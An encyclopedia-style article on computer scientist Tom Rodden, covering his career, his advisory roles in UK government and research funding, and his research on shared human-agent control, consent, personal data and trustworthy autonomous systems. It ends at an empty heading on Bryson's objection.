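# Tom Rodden on trustworthy autonomous systems and UK AI policy

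## Tom Rodden's career and his public offices

Tom Rodden is a computer scientist at the University of Nottingham who studies how people live and work with digital systems. In his field, human-centred computing, researchers design and judge computer systems by how well they fit people's activities, values and institutions, as well as by technical performance. From January 2019 to September 2023 he was also Chief Scientific Adviser (CSA) at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which ran the UK government's digital policy for most of that time. His research and public work overlap on autonomous systems, which are software or robots that make decisions with varying levels of human control, and on when people have good reason to rely on them.

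### Research at Lancaster and Nottingham

Rodden completed his doctorate at Lancaster University in 1990. The encyclopedia entry *Tom Rodden* lists his thesis as *Supporting cooperation in software engineering environments*. Teams write large programs, and one programmer's change can break a colleague's code, so they need tools to help them coordinate. Computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of how groups work together through computers, covers tools like these. For example, when several people edit a document at once, each needs to see what the others are changing to avoid overwriting their work.

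Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the broader field that studies how people use computers and how to design for them. Many of its lessons are small and practical. For example, a cash machine should return the card before it pays out the money, because people tend to walk away once they have what they came for. Ubiquitous computing puts computers into everyday objects and places, such as a thermostat that senses when a household is at home and adjusts the heating. People don't sit down to use such a device as they would a laptop, so they may not notice what it is doing or what data it collects.

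Studying such systems requires methods other than laboratory tests. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Thomas Rodden FREng* credits him with developing ethnographic studies and "in the wild" prototyping, both now standard in the design of interactive systems, and with overseeing their use in air traffic control, banking, tourism and disaster response. In an ethnographic study, the researcher spends long periods in a workplace watching how people do their jobs, including the habits and workarounds that no manual mentions. An "in the wild" prototype is a working trial version that people use in an ordinary setting for their own purposes. The researcher gives up control over the conditions but sees problems that a set laboratory task would never produce. The profile is a tribute to one of the academy's own fellows, and many researchers helped adapt ethnography for computing from anthropology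 and sociology.

In 2001 Rodden moved from Lancaster to Nottingham and became director of Equator, a six-year research programme that joined eight UK research institutes. An early staff page at the University of Nottingham describes its aim as developing new technologies that interweave the physical and digital worlds. Equator drew on anthropologists and people trained in art and design as well as software and hardware engineers. Its teams built some of the first mobile applications for tourists and staged performances with artists' groups, according to the University of Nottingham's profile *Pro-Vice-Chancellor, Research & Knowledge Exchange*. Rodden was based at the Mixed Reality Laboratory, a research facility and studio that now has more than 70 researchers and media artists.

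He also helped to set up Horizon Digital Economy Research, an institute at Nottingham that brings academics together with companies, public bodies and charities to study subjects including the ethical use of personal data. The government's biography, *Professor Tom Rodden*, says he founded and co-directed the institute, while the University of Nottingham (2024), announcing his election to the Royal Society, called him one of its founding members. The university's wording is probably safer because it claims less. The university also credits him with more than 300 articles, though papers in these fields usually have several authors.

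### Research funding, 2016 to 2019

In 2016 Nottingham seconded Rodden to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds university research in engineering, physics, chemistry, mathematics and computing. Its annual budget now exceeds £1 billion, according to Times Higher Education's *Keeping up with big tech on AI research 'never about competition'*. A research council decides how to divide its money between fields, which themes deserve a special call for proposals, and how much to spend on doctoral training, projects and large centres. Panels of researchers then rank the proposals. Ministers set the overall budget and can earmark money for national priorities, but under a convention called the Haldane principle they leave the choice between individual proposals to researchers.

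Rodden was Deputy Chief Executive of EPSRC from April 2016 to April 2018, then Deputy Executive Chair until January 2019. His title changed when EPSRC became part of a single national funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which began work in April 2018. He was responsible for research strategy and acted as UKRI's lead on artificial intelligence and on e-infrastructure, the shared computers, data stores and networks that researchers depend on. He held the AI role for about nine months, unless he took it on while ministers were still setting up UKRI.

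Those years brought a good deal of new public money for AI. According to UKRI, the Alan Turing Institute, the national data science institute, received a £42 million investment in 2017 as part of a joint venture with five universities. In the same year EPSRC put £17.3 million into university projects alongside a larger government programme for robotics and AI, as reported in ITPro's *Government promises £93m funding for AI over next four years*. Early in 2018 UKRI invited bids for between 10 and 20 new centres for doctoral training in AI, which teach PhD students in groups. The centres were a response to *Growing the AI Industry in the UK*, a review for the government by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti, which recommended 200 more AI doctoral places a year.

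The competition for doctoral centres is the scheme most closely connected to Rodden's office. Bournemouth University's *Funding opportunity UKRI Centres for Doctoral Training in Artificial Intelligence call* (2018) gave 28 March 2018 as the deadline for outline bids and left the date for full proposals open. The full-proposal stage, which was more decisive, therefore came after UKRI had started work with Rodden as its lead on AI. He was also in charge of EPSRC's research strategy when the 2017 money was distributed. Neither role is evidence that he proposed or argued for a scheme, or picked a winner. Ministers, the council's other executives and the panels also had a say.

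### What a Chief Scientific Adviser does

Most UK government departments have a CSA, often an academic on secondment, who brings scientific and engineering evidence into the department's decisions. Appointments usually last three years and can run to five, according to *Chief Scientific Advisers Network in Action* (2025). Judging by DSIT's advertisement for its own post, *Chief Scientific Adviser*, a CSA advises ministers, checks that the evidence behind policies is sound, oversees the quality of research that the department commissions, and builds links with universities and funders. The CSA also publishes a list of questions that the department would like researchers to help answer.

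A CSA has no power to decide policy. In July 2023, Greg Clark, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser and head of the CSA network, whether the government's forthcoming response on AI regulation would have her confidence. She answered, "I can advise them. They get to say what they want to say" (transcript, Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *The work of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser*, 2023). McLean was the most senior scientific adviser in government, so the same limit applied to Rodden at DCMS.

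There is less agreement on how hard an adviser should push. Older official guidance described the departmental CSA as a "licensed dissident", and Chi Onwurah, Clark's successor as chair, put the phrase to several advisers in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government Chief Scientific Adviser and departmental Chief Scientific Advisers* (2025). Christopher Johnson, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was uncomfortable with it. Tamsin Mather, who was covering part of the role at the Ministry of Defence, preferred "critical friend" but thought the duty to challenge was vital. Mather had been in the job for almost four months and had not seen a minister or asked to see one. Lucy Chappell, the health department's adviser, saw ministers regularly.

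Formal powers vary just as widely. The defence CSA manages a research budget of about £500 million, and the health CSA runs the National Institute for Health and Care Research. The best-documented part of Rodden's own work at DCMS, the Events Research Programme, also involved much more than giving advice. Three departments used the programme during the Covid pandemic to study how the virus might spread at large gatherings. According to *Chief Scientific Advisers Network in Action*, the DCMS adviser and a counterpart at the business department designed and delivered it together. They set up science boards and a joint programme board, and the project took four months from idea to delivery. Teams placed sensors at 37 pilot events to record crowd behaviour and environmental conditions, and by the university's figures more than five million people attended. The recommendations, on matters such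 as ventilation and occupancy, helped events restart.

There is much less evidence of Rodden's influence on digital policy. The Alan Turing Institute credits him in a speaker biography with helping to shape the regulatory position on emerging technologies such as AI. That may well be right, but advice to ministers mostly stays private, and outsiders can rarely trace a line in a published policy to the adviser who suggested it.

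### Whether he also advised DSIT

On 7 February 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which took over the digital and technology group from DCMS, along with science and innovation officials from the business department and the Cabinet Office. DCMS kept culture, media and sport and dropped "Digital" from its name. AI policy therefore moved out of Rodden's department about eight months before he left, which raises the question of whether he continued to cover it.

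He did not do so as DSIT's CSA, because DSIT had none. When the MP Aaron Bell suggested this to McLean in July 2023, McLean agreed and said the advertisement was about to go out. McLean added that DSIT, which now housed both UKRI and the digital part of DCMS, "desperately needs its own CSA". In the same session, McLean referred to Rodden as the adviser "from DCMS" who was coming to the end of his five years. Applications for the DSIT job closed on 11 December 2023, more than two months after Rodden left government. In April 2024, DSIT (2024) named Johnson as its first Chief Scientific Adviser, to start in July.

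Johnson later told MPs that before he arrived, the department had the National Technology Adviser, Dave Smith. This is consistent with Smith having written the foreword to DSIT's *Areas of Research Interest 2024*, the kind of document for which a CSA is normally responsible. But Smith's post was still vacant in July 2023, so DSIT had neither adviser for its first five months. The government's page *Chief Scientific Advisers* mentions only "alternative arrangements" for departments without a CSA. Officials who had worked with Rodden at DCMS may have kept asking for his views after they moved to DSIT, and the dates don't rule this out.

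The biographies give no sign of a second appointment. The government's page on Rodden is weak evidence, since its text dates from before he started at DCMS. The University of Nottingham's *Welcome to Professor Tom Rodden, new Pro-Vice-Chancellor for Research and Knowledge Exchange* (2023) is stronger evidence, because it appeared just after he left and lists only DCMS. The reorganisation does not seem to have caused his departure. In the University of Nottingham's *Professor Tom Rodden is new Pro-Vice-Chancellor for Research and Knowledge Exchange* (2023), colleagues were already congratulating him on his next job on 19 January 2023, nearly three weeks before DSIT existed.

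The government published its white paper on AI regulation at the end of March 2023, after the digital officials had moved from DCMS to DSIT. Rodden could have advised on the earlier AI policy work while it was still with DCMS, but his post gave him no formal link to DSIT's decisions. Tom Crick, a professor of digital policy, took over as CSA at DCMS in November 2023.

### Posts since October 2023

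Rodden became Nottingham's Pro-Vice-Chancellor for Research and Knowledge Exchange on 2 October 2023, and the university still listed him in the post in March 2026. He sits on the university's executive board, is responsible for its research portfolio and chairs the company that manages its spinout businesses. He also chairs the executive management team of Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a publicly funded research consortium. RAi UK's *Professor Tom Rodden CBE FRS FREng FBCS FACM* describes him as the university's "incoming" Pro-Vice-Chancellor, so his RAi UK role began first. He became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 2024 and received a CBE in the 2025 New Year Honours.

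His other national office is in the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the periodic assessment of research at UK universities. Its results guide the distribution of about £2 billion of public money a year, according to Ounsworth (2024) in *Research England appoints Professor Tom Rodden to key role*. Rodden chairs Main Panel B for the 2029 exercise, as REF 2029's *Main Panel B* (2026) confirmed in June 2026. He had served as an assessor in the 2008 and 2014 rounds. The panel oversees six sub-panels, covering earth sciences, chemistry, physics, mathematics, computer science and engineering. According to REF 2029's *Main panel responsibilities*, the main panels settle criteria and working methods in 2025 and 2026, then judge the universities' submissions in 2028 and 2029. They are responsible for matters of academic judgement, so Rodden shares in the decisions here, unlike at DCMS.

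## Shared control, consent and accountability in his research

Before he moved into research funding in 2016, Rodden spent several years studying how people should share control with software agents. These are programs that act for a person or organisation without waiting for instructions, for example by monitoring energy prices and moving a household to a cheaper tariff. Much of this work came out of ORCHID, a five-year project at the universities of Southampton, Oxford and Nottingham, which EPSRC funded with partners including the defence company BAE Systems (EPSRC, 2016).

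The ORCHID project involved 50 research fellows and doctoral students and produced 250 publications, according to its final report (ORCHID, 2016). Nick Jennings of Southampton, who was himself a chief scientific adviser to the government in 2014, led the project. Rodden headed the Nottingham group and ran one of the five research strands, on how control should pass between people and agents.

### Human-agent collectives

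*Human-Agent Collectives*, by Jennings, Moreau and colleagues (2014), is the main statement of the project's ideas. Rodden is one of its seven authors, who are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who contributed what. A human-agent collective is a group of people and software agents in which either may lead, and the lead can change during a task. In most earlier systems the user was in charge and the software was a tool. The authors thought this was already changing, since drivers routinely obeyed their navigation systems without question.

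They set out four requirements for such groups. One is flexible autonomy, in which an agent sometimes acts alone and sometimes under close human direction. Another is agile teaming, in which people and agents can form a team for one job and disband it afterwards. They expected collectives to grow to hundreds or thousands of members, but the algorithms of the time could coordinate only tens.

Incentive engineering means designing rewards that lead people with their own motives towards a result that is good for everyone. A scheme that works in one setting can fail in another. The winners of the Red Balloon Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, rewarded people for finding balloons and for recruiting friends. Essentially the same scheme attracted very few volunteers to the MyHeartMap Challenge, which appealed mostly to people's wish to save heart attack patients.

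The last requirement, an accountable information infrastructure, is a set of records that lets people check the group's information and audit its decisions. These records describe provenance, meaning what a piece of information derives from, who is responsible for it and how they produced it. People's activities are hard to capture, so the records will have gaps. The article is a research agenda that presents all four requirements as problems still to solve.

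### The disaster-response example

Jennings and colleagues illustrated the idea with the aftermath of a natural disaster, involving rescue teams, aid organisations, reporters and residents. Some organisations have drones, and some residents have put up their own sensors. People did this after the Fukushima nuclear accident, deploying more than 500 Geiger counters within two weeks. Readings from homemade sensors may be less reliable than an international agency's, so the system tracks the source of each reading.

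At the start of the day, people register their availability, equipment and preferred tasks. A person or a software agent then proposes a plan that divides the work between teams. Responders can accept it, adjust a route, or object that it leaves out something important. The agents recalculate the plan after each round of changes until everyone agrees.

Once the work begins, a team of drones might photograph an area on its own, under orders not to disturb the responders until it has finished. A drone that has trouble manoeuvring in a tight space asks a person for help. It may also interrupt if it finds something important, or send its images to online volunteers for analysis. As the operation grows to hundreds of people and drones, the human coordinators leave more of the planning to the agents. They step back in when the agents make poor decisions, for instance by failing to allow for tired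 crews or a complicated dig.

Throughout, the system records where information came from wherever it can, and tracks the decisions of both people and agents. If nobody searched a street, reviewers could find out later whether an agent had ranked it low or a coordinator had removed it from the plan. After several days, residents may become less willing to help, or may help only near their own homes. The organisers could then offer double pay for urgent tasks elsewhere.

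This scheme depends on each side recognizing when it should hand over control. A drone that doesn't detect its own mistake won't signal for help, and a coordinator who has left the planning to software for days may no longer know enough to correct it. The problem remains even with more capable agents, because people probably check a good agent less often and so may be less ready when it fails.

The example was a scenario, though ORCHID built parts of it. In its outdoor game AtomicORCHID, teams responded to an imaginary radiation leak. The researchers also watched the training exercises of Rescue Global, a disaster-response charity, and built an augmented version of the "bird table", the map table where responders plan. They tried it in a real-world setting. Games and exercises can't reproduce the pressure of a real emergency, though they can expose coordination problems.

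### Why agents should show their reasons

In the article, Jennings and colleagues base their argument about accountability on everyday life, where other people can usually see what we do and ask us to justify it. Much of our cooperation depends on this. Software tends to work out of sight, presenting a recommendation or a schedule with little or none of the reasoning behind it. If agents come to exert as much control over a shared environment as people do, nobody will be able to question much of what happens there. They concluded that agents must make their actions and reasons available to the people around them, which they called being socially accountable.

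This is separate from the question of who should answer for a bad outcome, which the authors raised but left open. They also asked whether people would tolerate mistakes from an agent that was still learning a job, as they might from a trainee. In 2016 ORCHID still listed capturing and presenting an agent's reasons as an unsolved problem.

The argument also assumes that the reasons an agent gives are the ones that drove its behaviour. Today's agents, built on large language models, can explain themselves in fluent English, which deals with much of the presentation problem, but their explanations may not match the process that produced the action. A separate log of what the agent did and which data it used doesn't rely on the agent's own account, so the proposal for provenance records has held up better than the hope that agents would explain themselves.

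### Three studies of energy at home

Household electricity was a convenient place to test these ideas because sensors can measure it cheaply and people already connect it with money through their bills. Rodden was first author of the earliest of three studies, published in 2013 with four Nottingham colleagues. They held four focus groups with 17 people aged 25 to 77, who all regularly dealt with their household's energy bill. The system they wanted to ask about did not exist, so they explained it with narrated animations of a hand drawing pictures on a whiteboard.

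Participants had little interest in managing their energy use and could see the appeal of an agent that would do it for them, but they wanted to make the final choice and be able to inspect the agent's reasons. They also regarded energy companies as exploitative, and asked who would own the agent and whose interests it would serve. One group of viewers might see an agent owned by the supplier, and another an agent owned by the householder. Alan, Costanza and colleagues (2015) later recalled in *Tariff Agent* that the supplier's version drew much more critical reactions.

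Rodden's team recommended that an agent should state who owns it and what it may do, and that users should be able to replace an agent they distrust. These recommendations were based on people's opinions about a cartoon, and people may behave differently when an agent is working in their home.

Costanza, Fischer and colleagues (2014), in *Doing the Laundry with Agents*, gave 10 UK households a system called Agent B for at least a month. It simulated a future in which electricity prices change every 15 minutes, rising with national demand and falling when the wind blows. Users booked a time for each wash, and the agent charged an imaginary battery beforehand, when power was cheap. Each household began with £50, paid for its washing from that and kept the rest.

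The participants made 155 bookings and booked 77% of their washes. When the forecast price of a wash rose sharply, the agent texted the user. Some of these texts offered a cheaper slot that the user could accept with a one-word reply, but nobody accepted one. One student wanted to compare the slots himself, but thought he might leave it to the planner after using the system for longer.

Households that already planned their laundry adapted easily. A man with irregular hours struggled because he couldn't tell days ahead when he would have enough dirty clothes. One mother put off washing her curtains on a fine drying day because the price was high. She also ran smaller loads to make planning easier, which may have wasted energy. Most people did not think about the battery and treated the system as a way to organise themselves.

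Alan and colleagues then tested automated switching between electricity tariffs, with 10 people for 14 days and another 12 people for 42 days. The tariffs were simulated, but each participant's real electricity use determined how much of a starting budget they could keep. Tariff Agent could be set to suggest a change by text, to switch tariffs and confirm by text, or to switch without confirming. Everyone started on suggestions only. Five of the 10 people in the shorter trial and four of the 12 in the longer one moved to automatic switching with confirmation, but no one chose automatic switching without it.

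Nine people let the agent switch for them, and many of the others may simply have kept the default, so this is not clear evidence that people refused to hand over control. The two automatic settings differed only in the confirmation text, so the result mainly shows that people wanted to know what the agent had done.

The agent was deliberately basic. It predicted that tomorrow's electricity use would match yesterday's, and in the longer trial it identified the best tariff 65% of the time. Users could correct the forecast if they were expecting guests or planning to do the laundry. They did so 110 times, and the tariff was right on 85 of those days (77%). This is some support for shared control, although people may have stepped in on the days that were easiest to predict.

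Participants in the longer trial mostly blamed themselves when the agent chose badly. "I think it was always my fault," one said. Earlier research had suggested that people delegate to software partly to shift the blame. Alan and colleagues thought that being able to step in at any time made users feel responsible. They also suspected that people were less wary because a university ran the system. Some users wrongly believed that the agent was learning their habits.

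Studies of this size can uncover problems and their causes, such as the clash between booked slots and the weather, but they are poor at estimating how common a reaction is. Even in a random sample, a count of zero out of 22 would be consistent with about 13% of the population choosing full automation. This sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through personal contacts. Almost all the participants had more education than average, and only one person in each household gave an interview.

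The trials involved narrow programs and small sums of money, so how much of this applies to present-day agents is a matter of inference. Whose interests an agent serves should matter at least as much now, since that doesn't depend on the agent's ability. The self-blame is less likely to carry over, because Tariff Agent's errors were easy to understand and users often knew something that would have prevented them. Someone whose agent makes a mistake in the middle of a long, unfamiliar task has much less reason to feel responsible.

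### Consent in ubiquitous computing

An agent that manages a home needs data about the people in it, and they have to agree to how that data is used. Rodden studied this problem with Ewa Luger and Stuart Moran. ORCHID's *Flexible Autonomy* project page lists several of their papers on consent among the outputs of Rodden's strand.

*Consent for All* (2013) examined the terms and conditions of energy suppliers. According to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), the 2013 paper used the SMOG formula, which estimates the years of education a reader needs by counting words of three or more syllables. In the formula's simple form, the score for a 30-sentence sample is the square root of that count, plus three, so a sample with 100 such words scores 13, roughly the level of a first-year university student. The formula does not measure whether a reader understands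 the legal consequences of a clause.

In a video featured by Gizmodo Australia, Rodden said that the average user spends 1.5 to 2 seconds on terms and conditions, which typically take a university degree to understand, and he called for radically simpler documents. Simpler wording would help people who try to read them but would do little for someone who spends two seconds on them. There are also good reasons to skip such documents. The Behavioural Insights Team cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy would take an American about 200 hours a year.

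The collaborators also examined the timing of consent. Moran, Luger and Rodden (2014), in *An emerging tool kit for attaining informed consent in UbiComp*, called existing methods "outdated and inappropriate" for ubiquitous computing. Unlike a website, a sensor in a living room may have no screen on which to ask for agreement, and it goes on collecting data long after someone has agreed. *Human-Agent Collectives* similarly criticised asking people to agree to complex terms at a single moment, and drew on work in medical ethics that treats consent as more than a contract.

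The alternative is consent as a continuing process, with a real chance to withdraw. In *Demonstrably Doing Accountability in the Internet of Things*, Urquhart, Lodge and Crabtree (2018) cited Luger and Rodden's interviews with designers to support this idea, and thought that new kinds of device might let people renegotiate terms as they go. But people who ignore one request will probably ignore twenty, so a system would have to ask only about changes that matter.

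ORCHID's researchers also made a set of cards that prompt designers to think about law and ethics, and the BBC later used them. That shows some demand for the cards, but not that they improved consent. The final report still listed consent and withdrawal among the open problems. General-purpose agents make one-off consent even weaker, because a person who gives an agent access to their email can't foresee everything it might do there.

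### Human-data interaction and the Databox

Other Nottingham researchers approached personal data through the home network in Homework, a project to redesign home networking around the people who use it. The University of Nottingham's *People* (2012) lists Rodden as the principal investigator at Nottingham and others in that role at Glasgow and Imperial College London, though the project is often described as his. The teams built simple interfaces for understanding and managing a broadband connection, and studied them in homes for several months at a time.

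Richard Mortier, one of Rodden's co-investigators on Homework, became first author of the main paper on human-data interaction, the study of how people can understand, control and negotiate the use of data about them. Rodden is not among its five authors, but his influence is visible in *Human-Data Interaction* (Mortier, Haddadi and colleagues, 2014), which cites his consent work with Luger and a 1993 article in which he and John Bowers argued for looking beyond the screen to the organisation around it.

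Human-data interaction has three principles. Legibility means that people can understand what data an organisation holds about them and what it infers from that data. For example, a company could use smart meter readings to work out when a house is empty. Legibility can conflict with business interests, because firms treat their methods of analysis as trade secrets. Agency is the capacity to act on that understanding, by opting out or correcting a wrong inference. Mortier and colleagues did not expect everyone to manage their data constantly, only to be able to step in when they wanted to. Negotiability covers how relationships around data change as people revise their views or as laws and social norms develop.

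The Databox was a proposal to put these principles into a device. In *Personal Data*, Haddadi, Howard and colleagues (2015) described a service that would gather a person's data and keep it under that person's control. Rodden was not an author of this paper either. The service would run at least partly on a physical box, such as a home hub. A company that wanted to use the data would send a query to the box, and the owner would decide what the company could see and for how long. The box would log every action so that the owner or an outside auditor could check it. People who preferred not to share their data could pay for services instead.

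Haddadi and colleagues acknowledged that earlier attempts at such systems had not really succeeded. One team member tried to collect their own records and got more than 55 gigabytes, in many formats and still incomplete. The team also noted that a lot of data belongs to more than one person. A household's energy readings describe everyone who lives there, and Google still stores the messages that someone who avoids Gmail exchanges with friends who use it.

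Two members of the Homework team, Tom Lodge and Andy Crabtree, later worked with Lachlan Urquhart on a version for internet-connected household devices. They linked it to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations to follow its rules on personal data and be able to show that they do. Keeping data in the home makes it easier for people to see and control how it is used. The protection is strongest when outside companies process the data on the box and take no copies, because the owner can then cut off access at any time. Once a company has a copy, withdrawal depends on its cooperation. Users have this weaker protection when an AI agent runs on a company's servers and reads their messages and files there.

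## What makes an autonomous system trustworthy, and what makes people trust it

The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub coordinated a national research programme that, from 2020, studied when people have good reason to rely on autonomous systems. Its aim, according to Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, was systems that are "trustworthy in principle, and trusted in practice".

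A system is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on, and trusted if people rely on it. A system can be one without being the other. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

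More trust would have helped the people choosing forecasts, but in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues found that people can also trust a robot too much. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, and for half of them it did the job badly. Smoke then filled the corridor, an alarm went off, and the robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit instead of the door they had come in by. All 26 participants followed it, which could have killed them in a real fire. Some may have assumed that a university experiment was safe, but even those who had seen the robot make mistakes followed it.

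### Assurance and public judgement

The hub proposed testing a system both by formal assurance and certification and by the judgement of users, industry and the public.

Assurance means building a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In certification, an independent body decides whether the system meets a standard. Suppose a company wants to run driverless shuttles on a campus. Its engineers first define the conditions, such as low speeds, daylight and mapped roads. They then set requirements, for example that the shuttle must detect a pedestrian early enough to stop, and check that the training data includes people in wheelchairs and people carrying umbrellas. Tests on unfamiliar images and trials on the road supply more evidence. RUSI and the UKRI TAS Hub gave a session of their joint defence conference to AMLAS, a method that takes engineers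 through this kind of argument for machine-learning components. (RUSI is a defence think tank.)

The argument holds only for the conditions it covers. Many autonomous systems learn and change their behaviour, so a certificate for last year's version may be a poor guide to this year's. Someone also has to decide how many pedestrians the system can acceptably fail to detect, although the hub called this test objective.

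The public can raise concerns that engineers leave out. Residents might complain that the shuttle blocks a footpath, or ask who keeps its camera footage. But people are poor judges of error rates they can't see, and a shuttle that suits its operator may not suit the neighbours. Horizon's description of the hub gives no rule for a certified system that the public dislikes, or a popular one that fails certification. It would probably be sensible for assurance to set a minimum standard and for the public to decide whether and where to use the systems that meet it.

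### The £33 million programme

The programme came out of Big Ideas, an EPSRC initiative that gathered researchers' proposals for large investments, and UKRI paid for it from its Strategic Priorities Fund. Rodden's earlier post at EPSRC doesn't show that he proposed the programme. The hub opened in September 2020 at Southampton, Nottingham and King's College London with £11.7 million, including £4 million for small starter projects, according to King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* (2022).

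UKRI funded six research nodes, although some accounts count seven. University of Nottingham's *Nottingham experts join drive to develop Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) reported in June that seven were planned. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* then named the six winners: functionality at Bristol, governance and regulation at Edinburgh, resilience at York, trust at Heriot-Watt, verifiability at Leicester and security at Lancaster. Each node received about £3 million.

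In February 2021 UKRI (2021) opened a separate £3 million competition for up to four projects on responsibility. One node cost the same amount, so these projects probably replaced the seventh node. The £12 million for the hub, £18 million for six nodes and £3 million for responsibility add up to the £33 million total. King's College London still said there were seven nodes in 2022.

Three responsibility projects won funding. One, RAILS, studied how autonomous systems handle change over long periods of use, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *Funding received for long-term autonomous systems project*. This work is directly relevant to the problem of certificates going out of date.

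### Cats, robots and legal advice

The hub also funded smaller projects, including two that Schneiders describes in *Selected projects*. One was Cat Royale, an artist-led project about building an autonomous system and the trade-offs involved. Three cats shared a purpose-built enclosure with a robot arm for six hours a day over twelve days. In *Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans* (2024), Schneiders, Benford and colleagues concluded that the design of the enclosure mattered as much as that of the robot, and that people had to be there to recover from breakdowns and look after the animals. The project showed how much human work an "autonomous" system can depend on, but with three cats and one robot, it couldn't measure how often such a system fails.

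REGALS had £14,000 to study how far people rely on legal advice from large language models. Its researchers reported three experiments with 288 people in *Objection Overruled!* (2025). Participants read advice from a lawyer or a language model and rated how willing they were to act on it. When they didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyer's. In a separate experiment, people could tell the two apart slightly better than chance.

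Willingness to act on advice measures trust, but it can't establish whether the advice was right. The participants also had no real dispute and no money at stake. Even so, the result weakens the case for treating public trust as a sign of quality, because people without legal training had little to judge the advice by except how it was written.

### Rodden's part in the hub

Public descriptions of the hub name other people as its leaders, though some accounts call Rodden a co-leader. Gopal Ramchurn directed the hub, and the University of Southampton lists him as lead researcher. Derek McAuley was Nottingham's project lead. The University of Nottingham's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub* (2020) lists Joel Fischer as the contact at Rodden's laboratory. Fischer later appeared as the hub's research director in the UKRI TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), the programme for a two-day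 event on its results. Rodden is not among the speakers or officers in that programme, and his official Nottingham profile doesn't mention the hub.

A grant of this size usually has many investigators, so he may have had a role short of leading the hub. His known connections to it are indirect. DCMS was one of its more than 60 partners while he was the department's Chief Scientific Adviser. The University of Nottingham's *Thomas Rodden* lists more than a dozen papers he wrote with Ramchurn between 2013 and 2017, many of them from the work on human-agent collectives. The hub took up questions that he had helped to develop.

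### Responsible AI UK

Rodden's leadership of RAi UK is much better documented. UKRI launched the consortium in June 2023 with £31 million, and Ramchurn became its chief executive. Rodden co-chaired the leadership team (University of Nottingham, *Nottingham researchers receive share of £31 million to develop trustworthy and responsible*, 2023) with Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at Glasgow (University of Glasgow, *UofG lends support to £31m Responsible AI consortium*, 2023). RAi UK later listed Rodden as chair of its executive management team.

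RAi UK funds research teams around the country, and those teams deserve the credit for their findings. Its three largest "keystone" projects received about £3.5 million each, according to UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*.

PROBabLE Futures, led by Marion Oswald at Northumbria University, follows uncertain AI outputs through the justice system, from policing to trial and probation. Suppose a camera system scans 10,000 faces, wrongly flags one person in 1,000 and correctly flags the one wanted person in the crowd. It produces about 11 alerts, of which one is right. An officer who knows this will treat an alert as a reason to check, but a prosecutor who sees only "facial recognition match" in the file may think the match is almost certainly correct. Oswald thinks a miscarriage of justice is "only a matter of time". The team's work includes a checklist for police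 and a collection of mock-trial studies on how uncertain AI evidence affects proceedings, according to RAi UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

AIPAS, a separate policing project, drew on expert sessions and public consultations to develop 12 accountability principles, with guidance and an assessment tool. In 2025 five police forces were reviewing the guidance, which shows interest but doesn't mean they will follow it.

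The AdSoLve project at Queen Mary University of London develops ways to evaluate language models for medical and legal use. RAi UK reports that three NHS trusts piloted the project's toolkit, with a 15% reduction in identified demographic bias in diagnostic tools and a 20% increase in clinicians' confidence in AI-generated insights. The summary gives no baseline, number of clinicians or definition of bias, so the figures are hard to interpret.

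The confidence figure could even be a bad sign. If a tool is right about 90 scans in 100 and a doctor catches six of its ten mistakes, four patients get a wrong result. If the doctor becomes more confident in the tool and catches only two, eight patients do, even though the software is the same. A rise in confidence is good only if the tool is reliable enough to justify it, and to establish that, the pilot would have to compare clinicians' decisions with patients' actual diagnoses.

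The third keystone, PHAWM, is led from Glasgow and builds tools that let people without a technical background audit AI systems. Its team held three-hour workshops on health with 17 participants, including patients, teachers and parents, and worked with 96 cultural heritage professionals. Both groups preferred to record "events" rather than "harms", so that an audit could include good outcomes too. The team released a first version of its software in October 2025. The obvious next test is whether lay auditors find faults that specialists miss.

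UKRI named financial services as one of the sectors the keystones would cover but described no finance project, and RAi UK's 2025 list of keystone sectors leaves it out. The consortium's other totals, such as 157 publications and 36 influences on policy by August 2025, are counts of activity. The consortium planned to begin trials of responsible AI adoption in NHS care organisations in 2026, which could provide better evidence of whether patients benefit.

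### Rodden's case for studying people

At the launch of RAi UK, Rodden argued that effective collaboration between people and AI was becoming essential as AI spread through society, and that research therefore "must focus as much on the human and human society as the AI".

This follows from his earlier work, in which the result depended on how people and agents passed control between them, so testing the agent alone would miss many of the failures. The word "society" also includes people who never chose to use a system. In one RAi UK project, a team led by Stuart Reeves at Nottingham observed how people on public streets dealt with delivery robots in the UK and driverless shuttles in Sweden. A survey of a delivery robot's customers would miss problems such as a wheelchair user being unable to get past it.

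Rodden's "as much" is harder to defend. People can matter a great deal to the outcome without needing half of the research effort, and the right balance depends on what researchers don't yet know. If a model behaves well in tests and badly afterwards, they have to study the model, because interviews with its users won't reveal the cause. Agents that work alone for long periods also leave less collaboration to study, but they still affect other people and somebody has to answer for what they do, so his point about society holds up better than his point about collaboration. In a short press release quotation, Rodden probably meant to argue against purely technical research rather than to say how funding should be divided.

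### Bryson's objection to trusting machines

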